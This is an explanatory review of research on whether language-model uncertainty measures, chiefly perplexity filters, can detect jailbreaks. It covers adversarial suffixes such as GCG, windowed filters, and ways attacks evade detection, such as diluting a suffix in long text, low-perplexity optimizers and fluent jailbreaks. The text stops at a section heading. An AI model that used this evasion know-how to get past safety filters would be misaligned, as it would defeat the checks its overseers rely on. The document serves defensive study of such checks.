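# Is model uncertainty a useful signal that a request is dangerous?

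## What uncertainty measures, and why it might track danger

A language model is a program that writes text one word at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, based on the words so far, and uses those probabilities to pick one. Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but they do not always refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give an answer that its safety training would otherwise have it refuse. Developers would like to detect jailbreaks before the answer reaches the user.

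A model's own uncertainty might serve as a warning sign that a request is dangerous. The probabilities it computes anyway as it writes show how unexpected a piece of text was to the model and how widely its predictions were spread. Much of the research on these probabilities concerns factual mistakes. But if attacks, or the replies they obtain, change the probabilities in a recognisable way, a monitor could detect that change without a list of known attacks or a second model trained to recognise harm. Whether this is useful depends first on what the probabilities measure, since "uncertainty" can mean several different things.

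### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" assigns probability 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". More precisely, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model first produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that they add up to one, as described in Calvin University's course notebook *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models*. The software either draws a token at random in proportion to its probability or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

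The same calculation works on text that the model did not write. Feed in a prompt, and the model yields a probability for each token given the ones before it. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$s(t_n) = -\log P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

The definition comes from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) recounts. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of one bit and a token with probability 0.25 has two. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text of N tokens:

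$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(t_n)\right)$$

(That formula uses natural logarithms. With bits, the base is 2 instead of e, and the result is the same.) If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits. The average is 1.5 bits, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. Predicting this text is, on average, as hard as picking among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is based on an average, a few very strange tokens can have little effect on it in a long, otherwise ordinary prompt.

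Surprisal depends on which token came next. Token entropy describes the whole spread of the prediction, whichever token then appears:

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{context}) \log P(v \mid \text{context})$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the four words in the textbook example were the only candidates, the entropy after "so long and thanks for" would be 1.75 bits. It would be the same whether the next word was "all", which has a surprisal of 1.18 bits, or "that", which has 3.64. After "all", Jurafsky and Martin's model assigns a probability of 0.77 to "the" and little to any other word, and the entropy drops to about 1.02 bits.

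A token's surprisal can be much higher or lower than the entropy of the model's prediction. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is only 0.19 bits, but the unlikely token has a surprisal of 5.06 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and 1,024 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 6 bits, but the most likely token has a surprisal of only 1 bit. Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token, so the two agree on average, but they are only loosely related for individual words. *Can Entropy Explain Successor Surprisal Effects in Reading?* (2018) found a correlation of 0.45 between them across the words of a corpus of stories.

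How far surprisal and entropy diverge depends a good deal on how the words were chosen. When software samples a reply from the model's probabilities, average surprisal approaches average entropy as the text gets longer. When it always picks the most likely token, the surprisal at each step cannot exceed the entropy. A prompt is written by someone else, so its surprisal has no such limit.

Both measures react to wording as well as to content. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives two contrasting examples. A model partway through writing a price may split its probability between "699" and "499", which contradict each other. A few words later, it may split between "an" and "the", where the choice doesn't change the meaning. Token entropy can be equally high in both cases.

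Semantic entropy tries to count only differences of meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to the same question, ten in most of their experiments, and have a language model sort them into groups whose members imply one another. "Paris" and "It's Paris" land in the same group. The probability of a meaning c, given the question x, is the total probability of the answers that express it, and semantic entropy is

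$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

When the probabilities are not available, semantic entropy can be estimated by counting how many answers share each meaning. If ten answers all say Paris in different words, the semantic entropy is zero. If six give one answer and four give another that contradicts it, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. Counting is useful because companies do not always release the probabilities. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) notes that early interfaces exposed them but recent reasoning models often do not.

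### Several quantities under one name

The literature uses these names loosely, and only a paper's formula shows which quantity it means. Farquhar and colleagues use "predictive entropy" for the entropy over whole possible replies. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) estimates that quantity by sampling replies and averaging their summed surprisals. Dentan and colleagues use the term for the entropy of a single next-token prediction. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the summed surprisal of one reply, without averaging over alternatives. Many papers do something similar, so "entropy" in an abstract often means average surprisal.

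Even semantic entropy has more than one version. The formula in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention* averages the surprisals of the different meanings without weighting them by probability. Taken as written, it gives 1.74 bits when a model favours one of two meanings by nine to one, and 1 bit when the two are equally likely. The even split should score higher, as it does under Farquhar and colleagues' formula, which gives 0.47 bits for the first case and 1 bit for the second.

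A reply's summed surprisal grows roughly in proportion to its number of tokens, so long replies look more uncertain than short ones. Refusals tend to be short, so they can look less uncertain because of their length. Most researchers divide by the number of tokens, which removes the direct effect of length, though Farquhar and colleagues concede that this correction has little theoretical justification.

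### Uncertainty about what?

A prompt's perplexity score rises when its text is unlike what the model learned to predict. Harmless things such as typing errors, a rare language or a pasted table of serial numbers can all raise it. Entropy in the reply instead measures how uncertain the model is about what it will write. This can be high even when the prompt is clear, as when somebody asks for a name for a cat. If the model reliably answers garbled prompts with a request to rephrase, entropy can be almost zero despite the unusual text.

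Neither kind of uncertainty is necessarily about facts. Mason and Anand write that entropy "measures generation confidence, not factual truth". A model can fabricate an answer while putting nearly all the probability on one token at each step. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" will also do so with low entropy, so entropy can't distinguish an honest refusal from a correct answer. Still, in five models of up to 671 billion parameters, entropy separated questions with knowable answers from questions without them well above chance, though far from perfectly. But it measures a pattern in how models generate text that often accompanies knowledge, not knowledge itself. Farquhar and colleagues limit their own method in a similar way. They designed it to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed, and not errors that a model makes consistently.

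Uncertainty is even less directly connected to right and wrong. The vocabulary has no token for "this would be harmful", and the formulas have no term for harm. Safety training can affect the probabilities only by changing which words are likely. If a model might open with either a refusal or an answer, the split between them adds to entropy. Entropy is equally low whether the model always refuses or always complies.

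### What a detector might look for

Studies in this area speak of detecting "attacks" or "harmful prompts" without distinguishing between at least five targets. An attack attempt is a prompt that uses a jailbreak technique, whether or not it works. A harmful request asks for something harmful, disguised or not. A successful attack is an attempt that gets past the model's refusal. A harmful answer would help someone do damage. A deceptive answer misleads its reader although the model could have produced the truth.

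Attack attempts, successful attacks, harmful requests and deceptive answers overlap less than one might expect. Most attack attempts against a well-trained model may fail, so a detector that flags them all would flag many prompts that would not have caused harm. A plain harmful request uses no attack technique. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) counted an attack as successful when the model gave an on-topic reply, without scoring the reply's quality or accuracy, so a "successful" attack might produce nothing usable. A model can also give a deceptive answer when no one is attacking it.

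How well a detector scores can depend on what it is meant to catch. Rubenbauer and colleagues sort prompts into benign ones, malicious ones (harmful requests without any jailbreak technique) and adversarial ones (harmful requests with it). They aim to detect adversarial prompts that the model answered. Their larger test therefore counts clearly malicious prompts as negatives, along with harmless ones. That makes sense if the model refuses plain harmful requests, because those prompts then need no further detection. But one of their models, Mistral 7B, answered 62% of them. They estimated that figure by searching replies for refusal phrases, a method they admit suits that model poorly. A detector could score very well on this test without flagging any of those answers.

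AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank cases in the wrong order. For example, when Mason and Anand asked models how confident they were, stated confidence predicted accuracy with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to report more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Uncertainty measures are only moderately good at detecting wrong answers, the task they were made for. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on the same fixed answers to questions that require combining facts. With the model Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for token entropy, 0.70 for average surprisal and 0.69 for summed surprisal. Semantic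 entropy was no longer ahead on a set of yes-or-no questions, so no single measure is always the best.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a detector flags at a given threshold. It matters more in practice than AUROC because dangerous requests are presumably rare. Rubenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, so their detector flags a quarter of harmless prompts. If 10 in 10,000 requests were dangerous, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms to catch at most 10 dangerous requests. Its AUROC would be the same if half of all requests were dangerous.

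Both numbers also depend on which harmless requests a study uses. For their first experiment, Rubenbauer and colleagues had a language model write 50 benign prompts on creative, educational and technical subjects. They wanted clear boundaries between the categories, which make detection easy. Hard benign prompts, which resemble harmful ones in topic or wording, give a better idea of how a detector would perform in use.

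### Three hypotheses

One possible reason attacks affect a model's probabilities is that safety training covers much less than the enormous, varied corpus used in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text in general. Wei and colleagues proposed that some jailbreaks work because the prompt falls outside the range of the safety data but within the range of the model's general abilities, which they called mismatched generalization. Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*, share the intuition that an attack pushes the prompt away from the distribution used for alignment, and they report finding the effect in the entropy of replies. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives much the same diagnosis and adds that safety training tends to overfit the patterns in its data.

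Under this off-distribution hypothesis, attacks should look unusual, but plain harmful requests should not, because safety training contains such requests. Rubenbauer and colleagues infer that training a model to refuse should lower its uncertainty when it replies to plain harmful requests, because it has learned a stock refusal for them. Only prompts that get past that training should raise the entropy of its replies. A model without safety training should not show this pattern.

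This argument has a gap, because a prompt can be far from the safety data without being far from the pretraining data. Perplexity mostly reflects distance from the pretraining data, which supplied most of what the model can predict. Wei and colleagues define their mismatch as the case where a prompt lies outside the safety data but within the scope of pretraining. If it lay outside both, the model could hardly follow it well enough to answer. The original hypothesis therefore allows for attacks with ordinary perplexity, and predicts high perplexity only for attacks that also stray from normal text. Its prediction about replies is also less firm than it looks. Wei and colleagues describe a model that responds to such prompts without safety considerations affecting the response, so that response might be as settled as the response to any harmless question.

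Under the conflict hypothesis, a model can be uncertain from the start of its reply even when nothing about the prompt is odd. Developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. If the two goals influence the model about equally, the probabilities of the first few tokens should be divided between the opening of a refusal and the opening of an answer. Repeated sampling should then produce some refusals and some answers, so semantic entropy should be high.

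In an analogous case from outside safety, *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave the model Qwen3-4B worked examples of a rule, some of which contradicted the others. Average next-token entropy rose by about a fifth from a very low base, from 0.0952 to 0.1161 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Contradictory evidence inside a prompt differs from contradictory training, so this shows only that conflict can raise token entropy, and that the effect may be small.

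The conflict hypothesis is weakest where it assumes that competing objectives make a model indecisive. Two objectives can compete during training and still leave a model that consistently refuses or consistently answers a particular prompt. A refusal rate of 50% contributes one bit of entropy to the choice between refusing and answering, and a rate of 5% contributes 0.29 bits. An attack that always works has a refusal rate of zero and contributes none. If the hypothesis is right, uncertainty should therefore peak for attacks that succeed about half the time and fall for the most reliable ones, which is a problem for a warning signal. Wei and colleagues also observe that pretraining strongly favours continuing a response once it has begun, so any indecision may last only a few tokens.

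The opposing hypothesis is that harmful requests and answers are ordinary text. A dangerous request can be a short, grammatical question made of common words. The training data contains the kind of text that developers don't want models to produce, and Steindl and colleagues attribute the whole problem to models imitating it. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), when a model's safeguards fail to cover a request, it draws on its pretraining data to answer, much as it would for anything else. If that is right, a dangerous request should have unremarkable perplexity, and a harmful answer, once begun, should have low entropy. Studies that find raised uncertainty would be measuring how the request was disguised, and the signal should vanish when an attacker asks plainly or writes well.

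Rubenbauer and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. They argue that uncertainty should rise because malicious inputs lead to token sequences with little precedent in the pretraining data. They cite Steindl and colleagues for the effect on uncertainty, and the two papers share authors, so the disagreement is within a single research group. Which view is right depends partly on what training corpora contain, and that surely varies by subject. News reports, crime fiction and chemistry textbooks are plentiful, while detailed instructions for rare and specialised crimes presumably are not. For most harmful requests, the ordinary-text view seems the safer starting assumption.

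More than one of these hypotheses could be true. A machine-made string of symbols could be far from all training data, a polite and well-written jailbreak could create a conflict between helpfulness and refusal, and a plain question to a poorly trained model could get a fluent harmful answer without any uncertainty. Comparisons that change one thing at a time would distinguish these explanations. Comparing plain harmful requests with hard benign prompts of similar length and wording would show whether harm by itself changes measured uncertainty. Comparing the same harmful request with and without a disguise would show what the disguise adds, and testing a harmless request in the same disguise would show whether the effect depends on harm.

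## Perplexity filters against machine-generated attack strings

The off-distribution hypothesis predicts high perplexity for attacks that differ from normal text, and few attacks differ more than adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to prevent a refusal. It usually looks like gibberish, with word fragments, stray brackets and scraps of several languages. To catch such strings, a perplexity filter computes the perplexity of each prompt before the model answers and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

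### Why the strings look like gibberish

Most tests of perplexity filters use strings from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG changes tokens in the string over many rounds and judges each change by whether the target model becomes more likely to start its reply by agreeing. As *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out, this objective doesn't reward fluency. At most points in a sentence, only a few of a model's tens of thousands of tokens are likely to come next, so a search that ignores fluency nearly always picks unlikely ones.

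Attaching a machine-generated attack string can greatly increase a request's perplexity. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of Llama 3 to score a request to explain that cigarettes are good for you. The most surprising ten-token stretch had a perplexity of about 85 in the plain request and about 324,000 with a GCG string attached. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so the model was worse than chance at predicting the stretch in the attacked request.

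Strange-looking text is not always hard to predict, though. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that prompts ending in a row of 20 exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18. After the first few marks, the next one is easy to guess. (The row is GCG's starting point, and it did not work as an attack when they tried it.)

### The first tests

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the filter on five chat models of six or seven billion parameters. Each model scored the prompts it was about to answer. The attack strings were 20 tokens long and came from a search run against two of the models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a dataset of plain harmful requests. They also tested a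 windowed version, which splits a prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk scores higher than every chunk in AdvBench.

The plain filter missed 1% of the attack prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other models. The windowed filter missed none on any model.

This success has little to do with whether a request is dangerous. The researchers set the threshold so that every plain harmful request in AdvBench passes. The filter detects only the attack string, whether or not the string works. The attack succeeded 96% of the time on Guanaco but only 4% on ChatGLM, where most of the flagged prompts would have failed anyway.

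To measure false positives, Jain and colleagues ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions for testing assistants.

| Model | Attack success, no filter | Ordinary prompts that pass, plain filter | Ordinary prompts that pass, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 88.94% | 85.22% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 70% | 97.27% | 96.15% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 94.29% | 83.85% |
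| ChatGLM | 4% | 95.65% | 97.52% |
| MPT-Chat | 12% | 92.42% | 92.92% |
| Average | 52% | 93.71% | 91.13% |

On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary prompts and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. With Guanaco, the windowed filter flagged about one in six. With ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, it flagged fewer than the plain filter. This can happen because each filter has its own threshold, set by a single extreme prompt in AdvBench. Jain and colleagues thought rejecting so many legitimate requests was untenable. They found it more promising to send flagged prompts to another defence or use the flags to identify malicious users.

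They also tested an attacker who knew about the filter by adding low perplexity to the search's goals. The search could not satisfy both goals. As they gave low perplexity more weight, the success rate soon fell below that of the same harmful requests with no string attached. At a setting where the attack still had some effect, its strings almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Across different string lengths, 17% to 32% passed the windowed filter.

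This result surprised Jain and colleagues, because attackers had routinely beaten comparable defences for image classifiers. An image attack can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, whereas a text attack must swap whole tokens and run the model again to test each candidate. The researchers therefore attributed their finding to the weakness of the optimizers available at the time, and wrote that this weakness "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

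Alon and Kamfonas scored every prompt with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, rather than with the model under attack. GPT-2 has had no safety training, so its perplexity cannot reflect a learned tendency to refuse. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and compared them with about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension passages and programming tasks. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all of them scored above 200 except those that still ended in exclamation marks.

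A bare threshold worked less well than those figures suggest, because some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the share of attacks that the filter catches) and gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The best threshold, almost exactly 1,000, scored 87.2%. Lowering it to 400 reduced the score to 83.3%. A classifier trained on only a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens scored 94.2%. It was built with LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees. Length helps because an attack prompt contains a complete request plus a long string, whereas many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity are only a few words long.

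The classifier's main advantage was fewer false alarms. The published scores and counts imply about one false alarm among the roughly 26,000 harmless prompts in the test set, compared with about 250 for the threshold of 400. Even the threshold's rate, about 1%, is much lower than the 6.3% in Jain and colleagues' plain test. The scoring models, thresholds and harmless prompts all differed, so neither rate is much of a guide to how a filter would perform on a real service's traffic. Alon and Kamfonas themselves wanted data closer to real interactions.

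The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attack prompts in the test set but none of the 23 written by people. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge this limit in their introduction. The machine-generated attacks used for training also came from one algorithm, and their strings were of similar length and followed short requests. The same kind of string at the end of a long document could give a quite different combination of perplexity and length.

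### Dilution and windows

The problem with long documents follows from averaging. Suppose a request has n₁ tokens and perplexity P₁, and the string after it has n₂ tokens and perplexity P₂, computed with the request as context. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then

$$P = \exp\left(\frac{n_1 \log P_1 + n_2 \log P_2}{n_1 + n_2}\right)$$

If a 20-token attack string with a perplexity of 10,000 follows a 20-token request with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 447. If the same string follows 180 tokens of text with a perplexity of 20, the prompt's perplexity is only about 37. A threshold of 400 would catch the short prompt and miss the long one.

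A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of text separately. Any ten-token window entirely within the string has a perplexity of around 10,000, however much text comes before it. Jain and colleagues cut the prompt into fixed chunks, so the result depends partly on where the chunks begin. A 20-token string always fills at least one ten-token chunk, but a ten-token string may be split across two. If the split is even, each chunk is half ordinary text and has a perplexity of about 447.

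Mura and colleagues instead slid the window along one token at a time and kept the highest score:

$$\text{MaxPPL}_W = \max_t \exp\left(\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1} s(p_{t+i})\right)$$

Here W is the window length, ten tokens in their tests, and s is the surprisal of each token in the prompt p. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged three of 600 harmless prompts, or 0.5%. With so few flagged, the actual false positive rate could easily be higher or lower.

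They compared this sliding-window filter with one that averages perplexity over the whole prompt, using an attack that places a string of about 25 tokens after a template of about 500. If the template had a perplexity of 20 and the string 10,000, the average would be only about 27. In the tests, averaging stopped none of the successful attacks. With Mistral-7B as both the target and the scoring model, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with or without the averaging filter. The sliding window reduced that to zero.

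The window did not help every model, however. When Qwen-7B scored its own prompts, the same attack succeeded 82.4% of the time both before and after filtering. Mura and colleagues therefore tried 13 different models as the scorer and averaged the results over the models under attack. With most scorers, practically no GCG attacks got past the filter, but the average success rate was still 15.5% with Qwen-7B, 19.4% with gpt-oss-20B and 30.7% with Gemma-7B.

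A larger scorer is evidently not always better, since gpt-oss-20B was the largest of the 13. A filter works best when attack strings have much higher perplexity than harmless prompts. A chat model that assigns high perplexity to ordinary prompts, perhaps because its later training changed its predictions, would need a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and more attack strings would fall below it. Thresholds also don't carry over from one model to another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) criticises perplexity from language models partly because the values are not comparable across models.

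Scoring a prompt in windows can cause false alarms of its own. An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over a whole prompt, and a harmless 1,000-token document contains 991 sliding ten-token windows, any of which can trigger the filter. A single long serial number might trigger it. Adding ordinary text to a prompt usually lowers its overall perplexity but cannot lower its highest window score, so a threshold that suits short instructions may be too strict for long documents.

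*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes an alternative to fixed windows. The method evaluates each token using both its perplexity and its neighbours, because the tokens of an attack string tend to appear together. An isolated rare word therefore counts for less than an unbroken run of rare words, and the method can mark which part of the prompt looks suspicious.

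### Harmless text that scores high

Very short prompts are a common source of high scores because the first token or two have little context to make them predictable, and there are no later tokens to bring the average down. Alon and Kamfonas could not compute a perplexity at all for one-token prompts, such as "Yes" or "thanks", because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict from. Such replies make sense within a conversation, so scoring them with the rest of the conversation instead of alone would largely solve the problem.

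Typing errors can also raise perplexity sharply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The extra letter doesn't change the meaning, but it puts a harmless sentence above the best threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found.

Alon and Kamfonas also saw high scores for short prompts that contained programming code, mathematical expressions, irregular symbols or words from other languages, but they did not give a rate for each kind. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false positives for the same reason. Encoded data probably can too. Alon and Kamfonas suggest trying their method on attacks hidden in Base64, which turns any file into a long run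 of letters and digits. A harmless file in Base64 would look much the same to the filter.

The evidence is less clear for rare languages. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English, and *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, attributes its weaker results with GPT-2 on other languages to less stable probability estimates. But when *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defences, tested a filter based on Llama-2-7B on 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, the filter let them all through.

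This may be because models trained mainly on English often split other scripts into single characters or parts of characters. Many of these pieces are easy to predict from the ones before, so the average surprisal per token can be low even when the model is poor at the language. Whether a language triggers the filter may then depend as much on how it is tokenized as on how rare it is. A service with users in many languages would have to test the filter in each one.

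Harmless questions about sensitive topics cause far fewer false positives. *SoK* tested its defences on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and the perplexity filter had the lowest false positive rate. The highest rate, 22.1%, came from a defence that uses a second language model to check whether a request is harmful. The perplexity filter does well because it doesn't respond to the topic. A question about how poisons work is in ordinary English, so it may pass a filter that flags a harmless error log.

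### Results from 2025 and 2026

GCG strings are still easy to spot by their perplexity. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) found perplexities between about 5.6 and 320 for AdvBench prompts, while most prompts with GCG strings exceeded 6,000. A threshold anywhere between 320 and 6,000 would separate nearly all of them. In Mura and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded up to 89.9% of the time without a filter. When the filter used a sliding window and the best model for scoring perplexity, GCG's success rate fell to zero on all 13 models they attacked.

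The same pattern appears in indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an assistant reads, such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an automated search that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against readable attacks. The filter also adds little computation, because a model already does most of the necessary calculation while processing the prompt.

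*SoK* is the main exception. Its filter let through 62% of GCG prompts, although its threshold rule was nearly the same as Jain and colleagues'. *SoK* set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a similar dataset to the AdvBench set that Jain and colleagues used. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 62% passed, but it followed the same setup and tested attacks on the same model, Llama-3-8B, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

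The rule may explain much of the difference. It uses a maximum, so a single oddly worded request in JailbreakBench could have raised the threshold above the perplexity of most of the attack strings. The choice of models may also have contributed. The attackers had optimised the strings for Llama 3, but the filter used Llama 2. Llama 2 has a smaller vocabulary, so it would split some of the strange tokens into several pieces, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict. A threshold based on harmless traffic, like the one Mura and colleagues used, would at least not depend on the oddest harmful request in a dataset.

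The *SoK* result also shows that a filter can flag many attacks while preventing few successful ones. The filter flagged 38 of 100 GCG prompts, but the number of successful attacks fell only from 13 to 10, because Llama-3-8B would have withstood most of the flagged prompts without the filter. Thirteen successes are too few to tell whether effective strings are harder to detect than ineffective ones.

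Optimizers have changed since 2023, as Jain and colleagues thought they might. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning* describes a newer search that produces strings made up largely of formatting tokens. These strings are still nonsense, but their perplexity is lower than that of GCG strings. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes an automated search that takes little compute and produces suffixes whose perplexity overlaps with that of harmless instructions. It tested them against Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000 and concluded that a filter tuned to catch GCG is not enough to stop them. Machine-generated strings therefore no longer always have high perplexity. Attacks in fluent language never did, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) calls the use of perplexity filters against them a failure of deployment, not of design.

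*Logit-Gap Steering* suggests that a defender could regain some ability to detect these attacks by scoring the suffix alone and comparing it with short harmless continuations. But in a real prompt, the point where the request ends and the suffix begins isn't marked. A sliding window can find it only if the suffix is more surprising to the model than what people normally type.

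## Attacks written in ordinary language

A fluent attack, a jailbreak written in readable language, may contain no passage more surprising than what people normally type. Perplexity depends only on how predictable the words are, and a prompt can become dangerous without becoming less predictable. Suppose changing one word turns a harmless 100-token prompt into a harmful one. If the harmful word has a surprisal of 10 bits and the harmless one had 4, the average surprisal rises by 0.06 bits and the prompt's perplexity by about 4%. Within a ten-token window around that word, perplexity rises by about 52%. By comparison, the typing error in "This film is goodd" multiplied perplexity by more than seven.

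Most fluent attacks add more than a word to a plain harmful request, but the added text is also ordinary prose. *Do Anything Now* (2023) compared circulating jailbreaks with regular prompts and found that most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts for games, stories and role-play. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of regular prompts. Length is a weak clue because many harmless prompts are also long, and it didn't help Alon and Kamfonas's classifier catch any attacks written by people.

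### The August 2026 audit

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested six defences against readable jailbreaks. Before inspecting the results, the researchers wrote down the assumption behind each defence and predicted what the data would look like if that assumption failed. A perplexity filter assumes that attacks have higher perplexity than harmless prompts. The researchers predicted that if this were false, the filter would detect almost no attacks at any threshold.

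They gathered 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. They tested the prompts on six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A seventh model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each reply gave meaningful help with the harmful request, and three people checked a subset of its judgments. Without any defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56.

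The filter used a ten-token sliding window. Testing six models on 100 prompts at five thresholds produced 3,000 records. As predicted, the filter flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

The figure of 3,000 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A higher threshold can't flag a prompt that a lower one lets through, so once the lowest threshold had flagged nothing, the other four could add no information. The filter scores the prompt, not the reply, so running the prompts on six models also adds nothing unless each target model computed its own scores, which the paper doesn't specify. That leaves 100 distinct prompts. With the same kind of 95% interval as the paper uses, zero detections in 100 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3.7%, whereas zero in 3,000 would suggest a limit of about 0.13%. A filter that caught 3.7% of these attacks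 would still be nearly useless, so the conclusion still holds. But it applies to prompts like these 100, and publicly shared jailbreaks often resemble one another. Granite also accounts for 260 of the 346 successful attacks.

A more serious problem is that the audit never ran the filter on harmless prompts. The paper concludes that the attacks score at or below the harmless range, and that no threshold could catch them without discarding most harmless traffic. Both may well be true, but the paper gives no perplexity figures for either group. The filter caught none of the attacks, which shows only that they stayed below the five thresholds tested. These ran from 2 to 10 and applied to a ratio that the paper doesn't define, so they are hard to compare with Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000. The paper also defines a semantic jailbreak partly as one whose perplexity is in the range of ordinary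 text. If the researchers applied that definition when choosing prompts, they were selecting attacks that a perplexity filter was likely to miss.

The attack success rates contain another puzzle:

| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 1.2% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% |
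| Phi-4 | 24% | 11% | 38% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 52% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% |

A filter that flags nothing should not change attack success rates. Yet Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11%, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5%. The most likely cause is random variation in the replies or in the judge's verdicts. DeepSeek's 1.2% is 6 successes in 500 records. Each prompt has five records, one per threshold, and 6 is not a multiple of five, so at least one prompt must have succeeded at some thresholds and failed at others.

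One other possible cause is a "token-ratio heuristic", which the paper says filtered another 803 records without any score above the threshold. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with zero detections. If the heuristic blocked those prompts, it could have lowered Phi-4's success rate, but it couldn't have raised Gemma's.

### Voting over altered copies

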